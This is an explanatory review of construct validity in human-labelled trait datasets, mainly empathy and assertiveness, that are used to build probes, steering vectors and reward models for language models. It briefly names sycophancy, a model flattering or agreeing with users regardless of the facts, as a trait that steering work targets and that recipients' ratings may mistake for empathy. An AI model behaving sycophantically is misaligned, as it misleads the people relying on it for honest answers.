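# Construct validity of human-labelled trait datasets used to build probes, steering vectors and reward models

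## Trait datasets, model controls and construct validity

A trait dataset is a collection of texts with judgements of some quality in them, such as how empathetic a reply is, how assertive an email sounds, how toxic a post is, or whether an answer is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with the user regardless of the facts. Somebody has to judge these traits because they can't be counted the way words can. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect these judgements to build model controls, which are tools that detect, strengthen or weaken a trait in a model's behaviour. The common kinds are probes, steering vectors and reward models.

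A control built from human ratings reflects whatever those ratings measured. If annotators' empathy scores mostly followed politeness, the developer gets a politeness control labelled "empathy", and it may pass every test that relies on similar ratings. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s as construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after.

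### From one rating to a control

In an invented example, a developer picks a reply from an online support forum: "That sounds exhausting. How long has it been going on?" The developer asks three annotators to score its empathy from 0 (none) to 2 (strong), and they answer 2, 1 and 2. The developer combines the scores, here by majority vote, and stores the label 2, which omits both the wording of the instruction and the fact that one annotator answered 1. The developer then runs the reply through a language model and records an activation, h, the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer (one of its successive processing stages) and word position. With labels and activations for a few hundred texts, the developer can build the first two controls.

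A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the trait from a model's activations, h. The developer fits the weights w and the constant b so that the score w·h + b is above zero for texts with a high label and below zero for the rest.

A steering vector is a direction that the developer adds to activations to raise or lower the trait in the output. The simplest method computes v = mean h of high-label texts − mean h of low-label texts, then replaces h with h + αv while the model generates text. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a probe whose weights w, once rescaled, also serve as the steering direction, so the probe and the steering vector depend on the same labels.

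To build a reward model, a developer has annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt x, then trains the model to give each answer a score R(x, answer) so that R(x, chosen) > R(x, rejected) as often as possible. The developer then trains another model to produce answers with high scores.

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from human labels and tested their effect on model replies. The labels came from EPITOME, a framework and dataset of peer-support exchanges that scores three components of empathy as 0, 1 or 2: emotional reactions, interpretations of the other person's situation, and explorations, which are questions inviting the person to say more. For each component, they drew 100 exchanges labelled 1 or 2 and 100 labelled 0, and averaged each group's activations at the last token (word fragment) of the reply. They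 subtracted the second average from the first and added the result at layer 15 of three open models. With α = 1, the explorations vector raised the average exploration score of Llama 3.1's replies from 0.15 to 0.72. An automatic classifier, also trained on human empathy labels, produced those scores. Human judgements therefore shaped both the vector and the scores, so the result would not reveal an error common to both. Ha and colleagues call the scores a proxy for human annotation.

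### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how psychologists can validate a test of a trait that nobody can observe directly. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks can later compare the scores with job performance, but a psychologist who claims that a test measures proneness to anxiety has no comparable outcome to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed gathering several kinds of evidence, guided by a theory of what the trait should and should not correlate with.

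Their worked example is a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) X might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. But X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is and .68 with an established anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class, vocational aim and values are negligible. The near-zero correlations are as informative as the high ones, because a measure of ambition should have correlated with those last three variables.

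In another of their examples, a researcher checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist has rated an easygoing patient as rigid, and decided on that rating because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to treat the rating as the standard for judging the drawing test, since both are partial samples of the same trait. Annotators' labels, which developers call ground truth, are likewise just one measure of a trait.

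Campbell and Fiske (1959) presented the idea as a table in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so separating the two requires at least two traits and two methods. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same concept agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not merely track a different concept. In the invented table below, annotators and recipients both rate the empathy and politeness of support replies. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, meaning how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated.

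| | Empathy, annotators | Politeness, annotators | Empathy, recipients | Politeness, recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, annotators | (.85) | | | |
| Politeness, annotators | .40 | (.88) | | |
| Empathy, recipients | .60 | .20 | (.80) | |
| Politeness, recipients | .18 | .55 | .35 | (.82) |

Annotators' and recipients' scores correlate .60 for empathy and .55 for politeness, which is the convergent evidence. Both correlations are higher than those between different traits scored by different raters (.20 and .18). They are also higher than those between different traits scored by the same raters (.40 and .35), a harder test that Campbell and Fiske found measures usually fail. If the annotators' empathy scores instead correlated .80 with their own politeness scores and only .20 with the recipients' empathy scores, the reliability would still be .85, but the "empathy" column would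 mostly measure politeness.

### Why agreement is not enough

Reliability is the consistency of ratings, and dataset papers usually report it as agreement among annotators. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on a continuum. In their account, reliability is agreement between attempts to measure the same trait by very similar methods, and validity is agreement between attempts that use very different methods. Agreement among three annotators with the same instruction and screen is close to the reliability end.

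Adding annotators makes ratings more consistent but does not remove a bias that all the annotators share. If annotator j's score for text i is tᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where t is the trait, b is the shared bias and e is individual noise, then averaging over many annotators shrinks e towards zero but leaves t + b. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, make the same point with height. The average of many ruler readings settles on a person's true height only if the ruler is unbiased, and self-reported heights on dating websites are biased because men overstate theirs more often, and by more, than women do. They compare reliability to statistical precision and validity to unbiasedness, and stress that validity is a matter of degree.

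Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1934 study in which peer ratings were reliable but showed little evidence of validity. Schoolchildren judged one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same four traits. The peer ratings had reliabilities of .74 to .89 but correlated only .10 to .16 with the word test for the same trait. The word test's low reliability, .28 to .42, explains part of this, but the standard correction for unreliability raises the four correlations only to between about .18 and .28. The peer ratings also separated the traits poorly. Courtesy correlated .74 with honesty and .76 with school drive, nearly as high as its own reliability of .82. The children seem to have based all four ratings on one general opinion of each classmate.

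### Concept, definition, instrument, score

Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition into computer science through cases where a convenient number had replaced a concept. Their clearest example is American software that was meant to pick the patients with the greatest care needs for extra medical support, but used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

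*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to generative AI with a four-level framework from political science. A background concept is everything people might mean by a word. A systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could notice. Instruments are the annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules used to apply the definition, and measurements are the scores they produce. For text that demeans social groups, the definition might list particular patterns, such as likening a group to an animal, and the instrument might be trained annotators who count them. To test discriminant validity, researchers would compare the counts with a measure of merely hostile text.

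Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. They point to two well-known stereotyping benchmarks whose developers gave crowdworkers a loose definition and left them to decide, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, which found that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and slightly under half reported no validation.

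Keeping the levels apart helps to locate a fault. Ha and colleagues scored their steered replies a second time with a language model, GPT-5-mini, using the original EPITOME annotation instructions. On interpretations, the classifier gave Llama's unsteered replies 0.46 out of 2, while the language model gave them 1.88. Strong steering raised the classifier's score to 1.54 but the language model's only to 1.94. The language model's score was already near the top of the scale, so its small rise is weak evidence about the vector. But such a wide gap before any steering, under nominally the same definition, is a failure of convergent validity and suggests that the fault lies in the instruments.

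Writing definitions is slow work, and Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues including Wallach (2026) tested whether AI can help. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, they had a language model draft structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. They warn against the usual shortcut of having crowdworkers label by their own implicit understanding, then using a classifier trained on those labels in place of a definition. The model's drafts also had faults. One defined emotional support partly by the presence of phrases such as "here for you", which a program can check with perfect consistency but a cold reply can contain. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), written for economists, similarly argues that AI can draft rubrics with little effort, but that choosing the one that answers the research question takes theory and knowledge of the setting.

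### Sampling confounds and labelling confounds

A confound is another attribute of the texts that is correlated with the trait. Common confounds in trait datasets are dialect, register and topic. A dialect is a community's variety of a language, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. African American English (AAE), a family of varieties spoken mainly by Black Americans, is the most important dialect for toxicity labels. Register is the style a situation calls for. A nurse writes more formally in a patient's chart than to a friend, even in the same dialect. Topic is what the text is about.

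Such an attribute can enter through the choice of texts or through the annotators' judgments. In a sampling confound, the labels may all be correct, but the trait occurs together with something else in the chosen texts. Ha and colleagues drew their high-empathy and low-empathy pools from replies to different support-seekers' posts, without pairing them. If the warm replies happened to answer posts about bereavement and the flat ones posts about exams, the difference between the two averages would contain grief as well as empathy. Ha and colleagues do not report that this happened, but their sampling does not rule it out.

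In a labelling confound, annotators let another attribute influence the label. Psychologists have called a version of this the halo effect since 1920. Campbell and Fiske cite the original evidence, in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. In text, annotators would show the same effect if they scored a post in African American English as more toxic than a post with the same meaning in mainstream English.

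Let t be the true trait, z the other attribute and y the label. A sampling confound means that t and z are more correlated in the dataset than they are wherever the control will be used. A labelling confound means that y depends on z even among texts with the same t. Fixing the first requires better-balanced texts and fixing the second requires less biased annotation, so neither remedy can replace the other. Wallach and colleagues note that the choice of texts traditionally falls outside their four levels, because social scientists often start from a fixed body of data. People who build trait datasets do choose their texts, so a sound definition and a sound guideline protect them against labelling confounds but not against sampling confounds.

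### Where human labels stand now

In much recent work on steering, language models both write the texts and grade them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from Chen and colleagues (2025). One prompt elicits a trait such as sycophancy and an opposite prompt suppresses it. The model under study answers both, and a judge, here GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep the answers that pass 50 on both scales and take the difference between the average activations for the two prompts. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) adapts the method to 50 behaviours. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) adapts it to eight harmful habits of emotional support, defined using an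 existing taxonomy. Low cost is an obvious attraction of generated data. *Curveball Steering* (2026) replaced sets of 200 to 300 examples per attribute with 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations.

Generated text also has a scientific advantage, because a developer can request minimal pairs (two texts that differ in one attribute and match in all others). Forum posts almost never contain such pairs. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) asked a model to write pairs for the Big Five personality traits that kept the situation and sentence structure constant and changed only the behaviour. To the extent that the model followed these instructions, this removes sampling confounds when the text is generated.

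The labelling is weaker. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences, including an assertive style. GPT-4.1-mini both filtered the training answers and scored the steered output, so a vector that reproduced a quirk in its assertiveness ratings would count as successful. Many of the scores shifted when they moved to new writing tasks with a different judge, but because both changed at once, it is hard to say which was responsible. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering researchers often use the same model to generate and evaluate outputs.

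People still check the judge, usually on a small sample. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report 91% agreement between their judge and each of two human raters. But they tested only pairs in which the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70, so they did not measure agreement near 50, the cut-off that decides which answers enter the dataset. In other papers, agreement varies with the difficulty of the question. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), annotators sorted 600 outputs into understeered, successful and oversteered, and matched the model's labels with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) asked which of two answers gives more emphasis to a given value, and reports a kappa of 0.51 between people and the judge and 0.41 among the people themselves.

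Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that such agreement figures are usually the only justification for replacing human raters. On Campbell and Fiske's continuum, these figures are closer to reliability than to validity, since the person and the model read the same text under much the same rubric, and a polite tone may bias both. An LLM judge could in principle do better than the people it imitates. Cronbach and Meehl's precedent is the thermometer, which began as a proxy for felt warmth and later replaced it. Outside evidence justified that change, such as melting points that came out nearly the same every time, whereas a kappa against human raters doesn't provide evidence independent of their ratings.

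People still label some trait datasets. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) presents a new dataset in which people labelled sociability, trust and competence separately. Human choices also remain the standard training data for reward models, though developers are starting to use synthetic data there too. For *SpecAlign* (2026), a pipeline generated the preference examples, and two doctoral students and a language model checked the labels.

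## Defining the trait: empathy

The invented forum reply in the previous section, "That sounds exhausting. How long has it been going on?", got an empathy label of 2 by majority vote. Whether that label is right depends on how empathy is defined. The reply names a feeling and asks a question, but it expresses little warmth, and nobody asked the person who received it whether it helped. A developer has to decide before annotation starts which components of empathy count, whose judgement determines the score, and whether the chosen texts can show empathy at all.

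### Which components count

Psychologists usually divide empathy into an emotional and a cognitive part. Emotional empathy is feeling something, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness, in response to another person's state. Cognitive empathy is working out what the other person thinks and feels, often by taking their perspective. Empathic accuracy is how correct that inference is.

*A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) surveyed how researchers in natural language processing treat the distinction between emotional and cognitive empathy. Of the 48 papers coded, eight did not define or describe empathy, ten left readers to infer a concept from the task, and ten gave descriptions that were vague or blurred with other concepts. The most common measure, used in 19 papers, was a single label or rating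 that covered only emotional empathy. Eight papers used several items to rate both emotional and cognitive empathy. Some researchers defined empathy as having several dimensions but had raters score only the emotional one. The survey drew mainly on one computational linguistics archive and is four years old, so it describes the period that produced the best-known datasets better than it describes current practice.

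EPITOME, the source of the labels in Ha and colleagues' steering experiment, does separate the components. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, adapted it from scales for face-to-face settings, with help from clinical psychologists. They illustrate the scores with replies to someone who writes that an anxiety attack is about to start:

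| Component | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice or facts scores 0 on all three.

*Condolence and Empathy in Online Communities* (Zhou and Jurgens, 2020) uses a stricter definition from appraisal theory, in which empathy occurs when an observer appraises a situation the same way as the person living through it. The theory lists six dimensions of appraisal: how pleasant the situation is, how much effort it will take, how much control the person has, who is responsible, how much attention it demands, and how certain the person is about it. Two trained annotators considered all six and gave each of 1,000 condolence replies from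 Reddit a single score from 1 to 5.

These definitions can rank the same replies in opposite orders. Suppose someone posts: "Dad moved into a care home last week. Everyone says how sad it must be, but I've slept through the night for the first time in a year, and I feel terrible about being glad." One person answers, "I'm so sorry, my heart is breaking for you. You must miss him so much." Another answers, "You can finally sleep, and you feel guilty because it took him leaving." Plausible scores would be:

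| Reply | Emotional reactions (EPITOME, 0–2) | Shared appraisal (Zhou and Jurgens, 1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm but mistaken | 2 | 1 |
| Plain but accurate | 0 | 4 |

The warm reply states the writer's sorrow, which earns the top score for emotional reactions, but it treats the move as a loss when the poster feels relief and guilt. The plain reply expresses none of the writer's feelings, yet it matches the poster on pleasantness, effort and responsibility. If a developer built a steering vector from this pair, it would point in opposite directions under the two definitions.

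EPITOME's interpretations score depends on how annotators treat a wrong inference. The warm reply's "You must miss him so much" has the same form as the guideline's strong example, "This must be terrifying", but its inference is wrong. An annotator who attends to form would give it 2, and one who asks whether the reply shows understanding would give it 0. If the developer adds up the three components, the warm reply scores 4 to the other reply's 2 on the first reading, and both score 2 on the second. A guideline needs a rule for scoring confident mistakes.

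### Whose judgement counts

The writer, the recipient and an onlooker can all rate the same text, but they observe different things. Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, used writers' ratings of their own feelings. They had 403 people each read five news articles, rate how they felt, and then write a message about each article as if to friends. The empathy score came from six items such as "warm", "tender" and "moved", each rated on a seven-point scale, and a separate distress score came from eight others such as "troubled". The final dataset has 1,860 messages. Only the writer can report their own feelings, so Buechel and colleagues could not compute agreement between raters. They instead measured the correlation between random halves of the items, which was .875.

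The paper calls third-party ratings a weak form of ground truth because an outsider has to guess what the writer felt. That is a good argument if empathy is defined as a feeling. But a developer who wants a chatbot to respond well to people needs empathy defined as a property of the reply, and the messages in this dataset are not replies to the people who suffered.

EPITOME's empathy labels come from onlookers rather than from the people who received the responses. Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts each. The crowdworkers then labelled 10,143 pairs of a post and a response, with a mean kappa of 0.69 between annotators. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a response expresses may differ from the empathy the recipient perceives. They decided against asking recipients because of the ethical risks of approaching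 people in distress, and they cite psychotherapy research in which expressed empathy correlates strongly with good outcomes.

Agreement was lower among experts who had not learned the same rules. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts rate 200 conversations from EPITOME and three other datasets. The experts answered short questions and had little or no training. On EPITOME's components, the median kappa between experts was 0.76 for explorations and 0.53 for emotional reactions, but only 0.29 for interpretations. Raters can easily see whether a reply asks a question, but they can disagree about whether it "communicates an understanding". Interpretations is also the component on which Ha and colleagues' classifier and language model differed widely.

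One disagreement shows how much the short question left out. The original crowdworker marked the sentence "I reconnected with an old friend", in a reply to a lonely person, as evidence of a strong interpretation. Kumar and colleagues treat this as a misjudgement because the sentence does not directly address feelings. But Sharma and colleagues' guideline counts a description of similar experiences as strong, so the crowdworker may have been following it. Under Kumar and colleagues' own framework, Lend an Ear, a supporter who talks about themselves can instead score high on "self-oriented", one of the things a good listener avoids.

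Experts don't necessarily judge empathy better than crowdworkers. For one of the four datasets, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the recipients, the people who had shared their troubles. On six of nine questions, such as how far the reply made the person feel understood, crowdworkers agreed more with the recipients (median kappa 0.33) than experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, so they could agree without any shared insight.

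Zhou and Jurgens also tested two "empathy" scores against recipients' behaviour. They trained a model on their appraisal scores, ran it and Buechel and colleagues' model on Reddit condolences, and looked at which replies the distressed person thanked. In a logistic regression, replies with higher scores from Buechel and colleagues' model were more likely to receive thanks (coefficient 0.18), while replies with higher appraisal scores were less likely to (−0.17). The two scores correlated only .343 on the annotated condolences. The evidence about thanks is rough because Zhou and Jurgens detected gratitude from a fixed list of phrases, and their appraisal model explained only 30% of the variance in the human ratings. Even so, a developer who optimised for one score could not assume that the other would rise with it.

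In *Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022), participants rated their own reactions to a news article and their conversation partner's empathy, and outside annotators then labelled each turn. These three views supply the different methods that Campbell and Fiske's table requires.

Who should judge empathy depends on what the developer wants to claim for the control. If a tool coaches volunteers in a counselling technique, trained observers can judge whether a reply uses it. If a company claims that its chatbot makes people feel understood, only the recipients can confirm it. However, recipients may also rate mere agreement as empathy, so their ratings may partly reflect sycophancy.

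### What the text can show

Even a perfect judge can detect a writer's empathy only if the text shows it. Buechel and colleagues' best model predicted writers' empathy scores from their messages with a correlation of .404, which explains about 16% of the variance. A better model might have explained more, but people can also feel a lot of empathy and express little of it in writing.

EmpatheticDialogues is limited in a different way, because its labels don't measure how empathetic the listener was. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* as a set of about 25,000 conversations for training chatbots. In each conversation, a speaker describes a situation in which they felt a given emotion, then talks about it with a listener. The conversation is labelled with that emotion, which is one of 32. Welivita and Pu (2020) chose the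 dataset for *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* partly because almost all the dialogues are empathetic.

EmpatheticDialogues is awkward to use on its own for a probe or a steering vector because both need low-empathy examples. If a developer takes the high-empathy examples from this dataset and the low-empathy ones from a technical help forum, the probe may learn to tell the two sources apart rather than detect empathy. This sampling confound can arise even if every label is correct.

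Some texts give no occasion for empathy. A patient who asks whether to take a tablet before or after breakfast wants a fact, and a reply without warmth is not a failure. If annotators judge only the reply, a score of 0 covers both replies that failed to show empathy and replies that had no reason to. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) therefore had annotators judge the question instead. Two people labelled 1,296 patient queries for whether an emotional reaction was called for (kappa 0.52) and, separately, whether an interpretation was (kappa 0.40). They disagreed, for example, on a question about pain and the menstrual cycle, which one annotator read as distressing uncertainty and the other as a request for a diagnosis. The annotators were chosen to stand in for patients and had no medical training, so they sometimes missed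 how serious a condition was, such as complications after a liver transplant.

The developer also has to say whose empathy the label describes. *It Takes Two to Empathize* (Hosseini and Caragea, 2021) points out that earlier studies of online health communities labelled only whether empathy was present, and so mixed messages that seek empathy with messages that provide it.

The four main datasets resolve these questions as follows.

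| Dataset | Texts | Who supplies the label | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buechel and colleagues | Messages about news stories | The writer | Average of six self-rated feelings |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Conversations about an emotional event | The collection procedure | The speaker's emotion, one of 32 |
| Zhou and Jurgens | Condolences on Reddit | Two trained onlookers | Shared appraisal, 1 to 5 |
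| EPITOME | Replies on TalkLife and Reddit | Eight trained onlookers | Three components, each 0 to 2 |

### What can pass for empathy

Warm wording is the most obvious thing to mistake for empathy. In Kumar and colleagues' study, crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 questions, perhaps because they credited good intentions. The experts judged "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as everybody's. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed, while the other three marked it respectively as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, and demonstrating understanding. At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations in that dataset that experts found dismissive.

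Emotional topics can have the same effect. Buechel and colleagues print a message about a couple's divorce, whose writer reported an empathy of 4.8, and one about a vandal who smashed Donald Trump's star in Hollywood, whose writer reported 1.0. These labels are probably right, because people feel more empathy for a suffering family than for damaged property, but a model can predict them from the topic. One of Buechel and colleagues' models used only the average of the word vectors in a message (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), ignoring word order. It reached a correlation of .385, against .404 for the best model. The models could therefore make most of their predictions from vocabulary alone, which includes both topic words and warm words.

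Differences in register and text source are harder to notice. EPITOME's replies come from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network. Sharma and colleagues counted a strong interpretation in 43% of the Reddit replies and 19% of the TalkLife replies. Emotional reactions were more common on TalkLife, where 48% of replies contained at least a weak one, compared with 34% on Reddit. If a developer pools the two platforms, a probe for interpretations could score well partly by recognising Reddit's style.

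*Investigating Stylistic Profiles for the Task of Empathy Classification in Medical Narrative Essays* (Dey and Girju, 2023) examines 440 essays in which undergraduates preparing for medical school imagined giving a patient bad news. Essays that annotators scored above 3 out of 5 for empathy used the active voice in 65–70% of sentences, and those scored below 3 used it in fewer than 65%. This small difference could reflect a sampling confound, if engaged students write more directly, or a labelling confound, if annotators reward direct writing, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

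All these substitutes are a bigger problem when a model uses only the reply. Zhou and Jurgens's best model explained 30% of the variance in empathy ratings from the distressed comment and the condolence together, but only 9% from the condolence alone. A model that doesn't use the first message cannot detect that the poster in the care-home example was relieved.

### Whether the datasets measure the same thing

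If several datasets measure the same trait, training a model on one should help it with another. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, using 18 tasks from nine English datasets, including the four above. For each of the 306 ordered pairs of tasks, they trained small layers added to the language model RoBERTa on the first task and then on the second, and compared the result with a model trained only on the second.

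Two of the researchers also rated every task from 1 to 5 on three questions: how detailed its definition of empathy is ("definition"), how directly the labels correspond to that definition ("link"), and how strongly the situation leads one to expect empathy ("conduciveness"). Zhou and Jurgens's condolence task averaged 5 for definition but 2 for link, because its annotators merged six dimensions into one number. EPITOME's components got 3 for both, and the emotion labels in EmpatheticDialogues got 2 for definition and 1 for link. Agreement between the two raters, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was high for definition (0.86) and link (0.83) but lower for conduciveness (0.46).

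The earlier training rarely led to significant gains and much more often led to significant losses. A model trained only on the condolence ratings predicted them with a correlation of .43. Earlier training on any of 16 of the 17 other tasks lowered the correlation, to .25 in the worst case and to .31 with Buechel and colleagues' self-reports. For EPITOME's interpretations, all 17 lowered the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) from .63 to between .55 and .61. Some of these drops are small enough to be due to chance.

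One of the largest gains was for self-reported distress, where the correlation rose from .71 to .85 after training on the empathy scores for the same collection of messages. This result needs caution because the study's model trained only on Buechel and colleagues' empathy scores reached .92, more than double the original .404 and close to the maximum that the scale's reliability allows. A jump that large could mean that the training and test messages overlapped.

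Poor transfer between datasets may reflect differences in domain or size rather than in definition. A model trained on tweets may do badly on counselling replies even if both sets of labels are valid. Lahnala and colleagues included these rival explanations in a regression that predicted the change in performance for each pair of datasets. They shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much the regression's R², the share of variance it explains, fell. Shuffling the difference in definition ratings reduced R² most (by 0.399), followed by link (0.292), data source (0.228), language setting, such as conversation or essay (0.176), conduciveness (0.105) and sample size (0.028).

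This answer addresses size better than domain. The margins of error for link and data source (±0.091 and ±0.068) overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. There are only nine datasets, each with its own combination of definition, platform and annotators, so it is hard for any regression to separate these three factors. The researchers who argue that definitions matter also produced the definition ratings.

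EPITOME allows a cleaner comparison because its three components share the same replies, platform and annotators. Training on emotional reactions and training on explorations each gave .56 on interpretations, which is near the bottom of the range for all 17 tasks and no better than training on an outside dataset. This suggests that domain is not the main obstacle. The components are distinct by design, so the low scores are not a flaw in EPITOME, but they are a reason not to add the components into a single empathy score.

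Lahnala and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether "empathy" is the right name for what a system needs, or whether a narrower concept would be enough. For example, Ha and colleagues' explorations vector could be called "question-asking", a narrower label that would be easier to validate.

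## Choosing texts and writing instructions: assertiveness

Assertiveness seems easier to define than empathy because it shows in words such as "certainly" and "might". In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of assertiveness to test whether language models sound more certain than they are. They drew 800 texts equally from five sources and had 14 coders, including three experts, rate their assertiveness from 0 to 10. They then trained models to predict the ratings. What the ratings measure depends on the choice of texts and the wording of the instruction, and the published figures allow a partial check of both.

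### Five sources

| Source | Texts |
|---|---|
| Persuasion study | Arguments by people and language models, from research on persuasiveness by the AI company Anthropic |
| News comments | Readers' comments from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* |
| Reddit debates | Arguments from the forum Change My View that changed another user's mind |
| Model-written fact-checks | Assessments of political claims by the language model Llama 3-8B |
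| Science findings | Single findings from research abstracts and science news |

Ghafouri and colleagues wanted varied texts because earlier tools relied on word lists or covered only science writing. But their sources differ in much more than assertiveness. A science finding is usually one formal sentence, while a Reddit argument can run to several paragraphs, and its author may write casually, concede points and address a particular person. If the sources also differ in average assertiveness, then topic, length and register all help predict the score.

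Suppose, for illustration, that the five sources have average scores of 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and that scores within each source have a standard deviation of 1.5. The variance between sources is 2 and the variance within them is 2.25, so the source accounts for 2/4.25, or 47%, of the total. A model that recognised the source and always guessed its average would correlate √0.47 ≈ 0.69 with the ratings, without using words such as "certainly" or "might". Taking 160 texts from each source does not prevent this. The developer needs a similar range of scores within every source.

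Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, collected the science findings to study certainty. Scientists rarely sound unsure, and in an earlier dataset 87% of the material was very certain. Pei and Jurgens therefore picked their first 1,000 findings so that half contained no hedge (a word such as "possibly" that signals doubt), 35% contained one, and 15% contained two or more. This gave the annotators a wider range to rate, but it also changed how well hedges predict certainty. In the annotated data, the number of hedges correlated at 0.55 with the certainty ratings. On a random sample of findings, a regression on hedge words predicted nothing (−0.02), which Pei and Jurgens attribute largely to the scarcity of hedges there. Some sentences also express plain doubt without a hedge, such as "Further research is necessary to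 understand whether this is a causal relationship".

Even within this one source, certainty varies with the type of publication. Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with the same findings in news stories, and scored both versions with a model trained on their annotations. The news versions scored as less certain, even after controlling for length and readability. Journalists may write more cautiously, for example by using "roughly" instead of giving an exact figure. In that case, the labels are right and pooling the two kinds of text creates a sampling confound. But if annotators read casual news prose as less certain, the model learned a labelling confound from them.

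### What the coders had to judge

Ghafouri and colleagues define linguistic assertiveness in their paper as the use of modal verbs, adverbs and other cues that signal confidence. They gave the coders a broader definition. Assertiveness was "how strongly and confidently the statement presents its arguments", and an assertive statement used "clear, decisive language". That joins confidence, clarity and decisiveness, which can come apart, as in these invented sentences:

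| Sentence | Confident | Clear | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The shortfall is unquestionably attributable to upstream non-recurrence." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "There's a 60% chance of rain, so move the wedding indoors." | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| "Nobody knows yet whether the drug works." | Yes | Yes | No |

A coder could justify a high or a middling score for any of them. The instruction's one worked example contrasts "This is certainly the case" with "This might be the case", which differ only in confidence, so it doesn't help the coder choose between those scores.

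Clarity is the most troublesome of the three because edited prose tends to be clearer than a hurried comment. A coder who follows the definition may score formal registers higher for that reason alone, and more training in the same definition would only make coders do so more consistently. The word "arguments" causes a similar problem with the science findings, most of which state a result without arguing for it. One coder might score such a sentence low because it has no argument, while another might score it high because it has no hedge.

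The third sentence in the table says firmly that nobody knows. Ghafouri and colleagues worried about this kind of text, since a model's explanation might sound assertive while asserting only that the evidence was insufficient. They had GPT-4 sort explanations by whether they called a claim true, called it false or did neither, and its labels matched human ones with a kappa of 0.75. However, the coders' instruction has no rule for firm statements that the evidence is insufficient.

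Later researchers wrote rules, but the rules conflict on how to score abstentions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model judge confidence from tone and wording alone, without using outside knowledge. A firm statement that information is lacking scores near 100, but other abstentions score near 0. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a similar tone-only prompt with no rule for abstentions, and a separate "decisiveness" prompt that gives full marks to any answer that dodges the question. The ban on outside knowledge is a useful addition because a coder who knows that a claim is false may otherwise find its author less convincing and lower the score.

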